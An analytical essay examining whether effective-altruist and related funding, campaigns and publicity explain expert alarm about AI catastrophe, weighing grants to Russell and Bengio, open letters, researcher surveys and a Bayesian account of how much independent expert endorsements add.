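A funder can use prize competitions to shape a debate without dictating the answers. In 2023 Open Philanthropy received 135 entries to a contest on how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Schukraft (2023), announcing the results for the funder, listed prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 and a separate $75,000 for the Forecasting Research Institute, reflecting the funder's interest in challenges to its own worldview. A donor who wanted only agreement would probably not pay for challenges, but the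 contest still gave able people a reason to spend months on this subject rather than another.

Ahmed and colleagues credit part of the movement's growth in 2022 to Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. The fund closed after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of the public alarm came in 2023, after this money had stopped. Grants can take effect long after donors make them, but ChatGPT's release is an obvious rival explanation for the alarm.

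Torres also describes spending aimed directly at the public, citing a whistleblower at a public relations firm who said William MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote his 2022 book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*. In September 2026 Torres predicted that Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) would bring effective altruism billions more. Anthropic went public on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever, so donors in the movement may soon have far more to spend.

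### How a campaign can promote a scientist without persuading him

Suppose 20 of 100 eminent computer scientists fear an AI catastrophe, each for their own reasons. Donors pay an organisation to draft a statement, find those 20, collect their signatures and call journalists. The public now hears often from the 20 and rarely from the other 80. The fear therefore appears more common among scientists, even though the campaign has not changed any scientist's mind.

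The Logic describes a campaign that worked partly in this way. In May 2023 Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute sent Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, an email with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Tegmark asked him to sign the extinction statement and said it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate" about the worst risks. Brena had signed the pause letter because he worried about lost jobs and companies taking people's data. He declined this time because he thought talk of extinction distracted from present harms. He did not know that the two organisations had shared a donor.

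Richard Sutton, another AI pioneer, refused Bengio's request to sign the pause letter. He read Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark to understand the worry and said he could not find an argument, only people using "all the levers to generate fear". A list of signatories omits refusals like his, so it cannot show how common the fear is among experts. The survey of AI researchers that Alexander reports is better evidence of this because it also includes people who are not worried.

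Bengio told The Logic that he did not identify as an effective altruist and was not affiliated with either organisation. His answer counts against the membership claim but is compatible with the influence claim, since organisers can use the name of a famous person who is not affiliated with them.

Gebru has criticised the content of the letters without making claims about what each signatory believes. In March 2023, she and three co-authors of an earlier paper on the dangers of language models responded to the pause letter, which Bengio and Russell had signed. They supported some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that its hypothetical risks were the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". They were also dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed. Hinton did not sign that letter. The Logic reported that when he left Google,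 some former colleagues were angry that he had not spoken up when the company's AI ethics researchers lost their jobs. Gebru was one of those researchers, but The Logic does not attribute this complaint to her.

Defenders of the movement can reply that the money followed people's convictions. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, a Canadian climate campaigner, became worried about AI in 2015 after reading several books, including a collection co-edited by Bostrom that contained an essay by Yudkowsky. Seven years later, a fund linked to effective altruism gave him two grants, of $87,000 and $17,000, that helped start his organisation, AI Governance and Safety Canada. The grants came too late to explain his worry, though they help explain why he had an organisation. His reading also supports Torres's account of where such fears come from.

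Funding may have more effect on people who have not yet chosen a field. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told The Logic that abundant money from effective altruists had "probably" influenced which junior academics entered the field and what they studied. If he is right, funding changes the mix of experts over time even if it never changes an established scientist's mind.

Other interests also pay to shape the debate. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI is about 30 times the wiki's figure for all of Open Philanthropy's AI-safety grants, and AI companies have many ways to promote their own view. Some of them may also benefit from fear of AI. Amir Hajian, a vice-president at the Canadian company Arteria AI, suggested that expensive safety rules would protect large companies from smaller rivals. The movement's donors are therefore one influence among several,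 and its critics would have to show that the donors' money made a difference that the other influences did not.

One commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already made dangerous superintelligent machines familiar, and that the Pope and the United Nations might have issued their warnings anyway. This cannot be tested, but familiarity with the idea does not explain why governments founded AI safety institutes, which required people who knew how to draft policy.

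In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker inside the movement, attributes most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples include the AI safety institutes, companies' safety policies, limits on chip exports and the draft code of practice for Europe's AI Act. He was playing down the role of publicity, but his account supports the claim that a small network shaped policy.

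Paying people to advance a cause is normal politics, and Torres does it too. In *Humor and Dread*, Torres (2026) announced talks with about 15 academics and activists to found an anti-TESCREAL institute, with a small amount of money already available. After the midterm elections, Torres (2026) appealed for funders in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* and hoped to influence young progressives entering Congress. Torres can fairly answer that scale and openness matter. Campos and Schiff describe AI safety as an elite-led project, unlike the mass movements around climate change or animal welfare. Brena's surprise about the shared donor also shows that even people asked to sign the letters did not always know who was paying.

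### The publicity around Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first stage of training language models, resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. The posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

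Coxon's colleagues largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) reports that safety researchers still employed at both companies said they shared the worry. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan to keep building.

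Torres wrote on 23 September that the publicity appeared to be "a coordinated effort" among TESCREAL people. A day later, Pirate Wires (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI-safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organisation. One source added that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, to coincide with Coxon's going public. If these anonymous sources are right, someone planned part of the coverage before the public knew of the resignation.

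Coxon could have been sincere even if the publicity was coordinated. He told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, so the timing probably cost him money (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, rejected Coxon's forecast but defended him against false claims about his career and an unsupported charge that he was a Democratic operative (2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Marcus valued the posts as testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think.

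A publicist can arrange television interviews but would find it much harder to get current employees to agree publicly that their employer might kill everyone. Torres could answer that many of those employees belong to the same close community, so their agreement is unsurprising. People outside that community also had reasons to discuss the warning. Merchant, a critic of large technology companies, thinks AI will not exterminate humanity, but wrote that the idea might help the movement against those companies.

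Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI was also about safety, but Coxon's announcement drew about 28 times as many views as his. Better publicity could explain the difference, but so could two more years of rapid progress in AI.

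## How independent the three scientists are, and what that shows

Critics of the account who cite Hinton, Bengio and Russell usually present them as outsiders to the TESCREAL movements. Testing that claim requires separate evidence about funding, contact and belief, because a scientist might take a movement's money without sharing its beliefs, or know its members well and take nothing from them. Russell and Bengio have both received large grants from Open Philanthropy. Russell's came long after he first wrote about the danger of AI, while Bengio's first grant came more than five years before his public warnings.

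### Grants, contacts and joint letters

The dates matter because money that arrives after a scientist starts worrying cannot have caused the worry. Russell raised the problem in his 1995 textbook. The table's starting date is March 2023 for Bengio, when he signed the pause letter, and May 2023 for Hinton, when he left Google.

Most of the grant amounts are figures reported by the funders. Open Philanthropy (2016) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) both announced the grant that launched Russell's centre at Berkeley. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists two later grants in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2019) and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Bengio's first grant appears in Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017). He founded that institute,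 now called Mila.

| Scientist | Date | Tie | Kind | Before or after his warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | By 2015 | Seat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board, with Bostrom and Musk | Advisory post | After |
| Russell | By August 2016 | About $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute | Funding | After |
| Russell | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years to launch his centre | Funding | After |
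| Russell | November 2019 | $200,000 for the centre's students and postdoctoral researchers | Funding | After |
| Russell | After January 2019 | $705,000 from Open Philanthropy to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for work with the centre | Funding | After |
| Russell | After November 2019 | $17,000 from Open Philanthropy to a firm publicising *Human Compatible* | Funding | After |
| Russell | January 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years for the centre | Funding | After |
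| Bengio | 2010s | Supervised a student who was worried about AI | Contact | Before |
| Bengio | July 2017 | $1.6 million over four years for him and his co-investigators | Funding | Before |
| Bengio | By 2019 | Read *Human Compatible* | Reading | Before |
| Bengio | Not stated | $237,931 from Open Philanthropy and $2 million from Open Philanthropy, both to Mila | Funding | Uncertain |
| Bengio | By June 2025 | Donations to LawZero, his non-profit | Funding | After |
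| Hinton | 2015 | Discussed AI with Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in London | Contact | Before |
| Bengio, Russell | March 2023 | Signed the pause letter | Joint letter | Same time for Bengio, after for Russell |
| Hinton, Bengio | May 2023 | Signed the statement on extinction | Joint letter | After |
| Hinton, Bengio | October 2023 | Led a position paper on losing control of AI | Joint paper | After |
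| All three | October 2025 | Signed the call to prohibit superintelligence | Joint letter | After |

Open Philanthropy chose Russell for its 2016 grant because he was already worried about the risks of advanced AI. In explaining the grant, it wrote that he seemed more focused on those risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, also describes him as an increasingly strong advocate of AI safety in the years before the grant. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out around then, so Bostrom may have strengthened a worry Russell already had.

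Open Philanthropy's grants to Russell's centre are good evidence for the influence claim, because without them the centre would probably have opened later and smaller, or not at all. Russell had about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a new centre without substantial further funding, and it knew of no other likely donor. It wanted an academic centre that would make AI safety part of mainstream machine learning, and it gave the centre about $17.7 million in three grants.

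Bengio knew people worried about AI risk for about a decade before he shared their alarm. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023, he recalled first encountering the idea about ten years earlier and paying it little attention, although one of his master's students, David Krueger, was very concerned. *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a forum thread about the 2017 grant, contains anecdotes of an earlier change of mind from commenters who were pleased to have won him over. One said Bengio had been "pretty dismissive" three years before and credited a Future of Life Institute conference with persuading him. Another credited Krueger.

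By July 2017 Bengio had proposed safety research to Open Philanthropy, which found "significant overlap" between his perspective on AI safety and its own. His laboratory, Mila, was already fairly well funded, but Bengio said he could productively use another $400,000 a year for this work, and Open Philanthropy gave him the full amount for four years. It also hoped to draw Mila into the AI safety community, since many of the most talented young researchers passed through the laboratory. A later Open Philanthropy grant supported research in collaboration with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

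The grant and the contacts did not alarm him, however. In January 2026 he told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that he had begun to understand the possibility of catastrophe roughly three years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind within months. His reading also contributed. Five or ten years earlier, he told Obsolete, he might have answered the worry with "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". Russell's book persuaded him that this was hard, and the new models persuaded him that there might be little time.

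If Bengio had not read Russell, he might have been impressed by GPT-4 without becoming worried. Russell's book draws partly on Bostrom, so Bengio's case gives the origin claim some support. But Bengio encountered these ideas through Russell, a computer scientist who had raised the problem before MIRI or LessWrong existed.

Bengio does not seem to share the movements' hopes for posthumans. When the interviewer asked him about the reported view of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, that arguments against building superintelligence are "speciesist", Bengio said this gave him "the creeps". He thought it should be a crime, as human cloning is, to work towards AI systems that are able to overpower people and designed to have their own interests. When The Logic asked him in 2023 what effect TESCREAL thinking had on his views, he did not directly answer in his statement.

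Since 2025 Bengio has also had an organisation that depends on donors who take the danger seriously. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to make honest predictions without having goals of its own. LawZero (2025) named the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy among its first donors, and Fortune (2025) put the total raised at $30 million. In August 2025 a grant from the Gates Foundation took the total above $35 million (LawZero, 2025). NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026, and in September LawZero announced up to C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments (LawZero, 2026). If the governments pay most of that, donors aligned with effective altruism will have supplied only a small share of LawZero's money.

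Hinton's record is the least complete. He received none of these grants, but that does not rule out other grants. He spoke with Bostrom, the argument's best-known advocate, in 2015, eight years before he left Google and long before his public warnings. MIRI's 2017 list of eminent scientists already included him. Hinton did not respond to The Logic, which found it unclear whether he and Bengio shared the worldview of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark or only their concern about AI.

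### What surveys of AI researchers measure

Even a complete record of three people would not explain why other researchers worry. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran what was then the largest survey of its kind, inviting people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of them replied, 2,778 in all. The median respondent put the chance of future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 5%. The researchers asked a different group about the same outcome, but specified that it would come from people's inability to control advanced AI, and that group's median was 10%.

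The second question describes a narrower event, so its probability should be lower. Respondents gave it a higher one, which suggests that many had no settled estimate and reacted to the wording. The low response rate may also have skewed the results, since people who find the subject important may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire. Grace's group, AI Impacts, began as a project at MIRI, so even this evidence comes from inside the network that Torres describes.

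Neither these reported results nor those of the survey of 1,580 researchers that Alexander cites separate respondents with ties to effective altruism or rationalism from those without. The surveys therefore show how common the worry is among researchers who reply, but not what causes it. A better survey would record whether respondents had read Bostrom or LessWrong, attended these movements' events or received their grants, and whether they did so before or after they became worried, because worry also leads people to read. Bengio read much more about AI safety after GPT-4 had unsettled him, so anyone relying on a simple correlation between reading and worry would wrongly conclude that the literature had alarmed him.

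According to Obsolete, the 2023 respondents gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, 13 years sooner than respondents had estimated the year before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, which suggests that many researchers changed their expectations for the same reason as Bengio. But the pause letter and the extinction statement also came out in that interval, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the technology from that of the publicity.

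Someone can also give a probability without being worried enough to act. In the same interview, Bengio guessed, with a laugh, that the share of machine-learning researchers paying attention to the question had risen from about 0.1% to 5%.

### How much an independent endorsement adds

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the worry about AI catastrophe is sound. Suppose also that an expert is twice as likely to endorse the worry if it is sound as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on evidence, each independent endorsement then doubles the odds. Endorsements that copy a single source count as one in total, because the copies would exist whether or not the source was right.

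| Three endorsements | Calculation | Resulting odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| Two copies of one source, one independent | 1 × 2 × 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| All copies of one source | 1 × 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on whether the experts made up their own minds. Experts can do that even if they learned the argument from someone else. A referee who checks another mathematician's proof line by line adds evidence that it is correct, because she might have found a mistake. Similarly, an expert who hears the argument for AI risk from Bostrom, and would have rejected it if it were bad, adds as much evidence as one who thought of it in isolation, while an expert who would have accepted it whether or not it was good adds none.

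Bengio came closer to checking the argument as a referee would, since he resisted its conclusion for years before accepting it. But he is not fully independent of the other two, because he learned about misplaced objectives from Russell and drew some of his case about digital minds from Hinton. His own expertise adds most to the question of how close AI is to human ability. The three scientists' agreement would also be weaker evidence if they shared a mistaken assumption. For example, if human-level intelligence needed something that no computer could provide, three experts who assumed otherwise could check one another's reasoning carefully and still all be wrong.

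The table also leaves out experts who disagree. Bengio and Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who has said that today's AI systems do not pose catastrophic risks. Suppose an expert endorses a sound worry 80% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time, so each endorsement still doubles the odds that the worry is sound. The expert fails to endorse a sound worry 20% of the time and an unsound one 60% of the time, so each failure to endorse divides the odds by three. After three independent endorsements, one such failure lowers the probability from 47% to 23%, and a second lowers it to 9%, slightly below where it started. Anyone who counts Hinton, Bengio and Russell as evidence should also count LeCun and Richard Sutton.

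Sutton's refusal is harder to interpret. His complaint that the books on AI risk contain no argument sounds like an expert's judgement that the worry is unsound. But Bengio told Obsolete that Sutton had made the same argument as Page. If so, Sutton may also object less than Bengio does to machines outgrowing human control, which would be a disagreement about values.

### When the source of a belief matters

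The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a belief only because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream of a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but chemists accept the ring because of later evidence. Likewise, a risk could be real even if Bostrom first described it while hoping for a posthuman future. *Views on AI aren't binary* reports a similar argument, that preventing AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever one thinks of the other views of people who developed the idea.

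The source of a belief does matter when someone would have held the belief whether or not it was true. A clock that stopped at three o'clock shows three all day, so a person who looks at it learns nothing about the time. Learning that the clock has stopped removes a reason to think it is three o'clock, but gives no reason to think it isn't. In the worked example, such a belief has a factor of one and leaves the odds at 1 to 9. So even if the discrediting claim succeeded completely, it would cancel some people's testimony about AI risk without showing that AI is safe.

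This criticism is strongest against people whose community selected them for agreement. If an organisation recruits students who find Bostrom persuasive, funds the ones who stay and loses touch with those who leave, its members will mostly agree even if Bostrom is wrong. Their agreement is weak evidence, though their arguments may still be good. MIRI is a partial exception, because it was founded to speed up AGI and its leaders had to give up that goal.

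The criticism is weaker against Bengio and Hinton, who both came to expect powerful AI sooner after seeing what existing AI could do. Bengio also told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year, because he now believed he knew how to build AI without hidden goals. That optimism is convenient for LawZero, which exists to build such a system, so it is weaker evidence of his independence than his change of view in 2023, when he had to question the value of his life's work.

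Questions about motive apply to sceptics too. Bengio told Goldman that AI researchers may not let certain thoughts arise "if they threaten who we think we are", and said he had once been like that. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists Gebru, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, among the prominent critics of the existential-risk debate. Meta was spending heavily on AI, so a reader who discounts longtermists' warnings because of their commitments should discount Clegg's reassurances for the same reason.

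Swoboda and colleagues examine three arguments from the popular debate, none of which is about where the fear came from. Gebru appears in their account of the "Distraction Argument", which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They restate it as a claim about four effects: such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies frame those discussions around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for hypothetical systems. On the first effect, they report that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the concern.

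If the Distraction Argument succeeded, it would show that talk of extinction does harm, but the danger could still be real. Gebru comes closer to the discrediting claim when she questions the credibility of people who switch from praising AI to warning about it. Someone who switches because warning has become profitable deserves suspicion. But someone whose beliefs depend on the facts should also switch when new evidence appears, and Bengio's account of 2023 fits this second case better.

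Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check the paper's explanation of the investment boom carefully. Readers can do so by comparing the dates of the investments with those of ChatGPT's release and the open letters.
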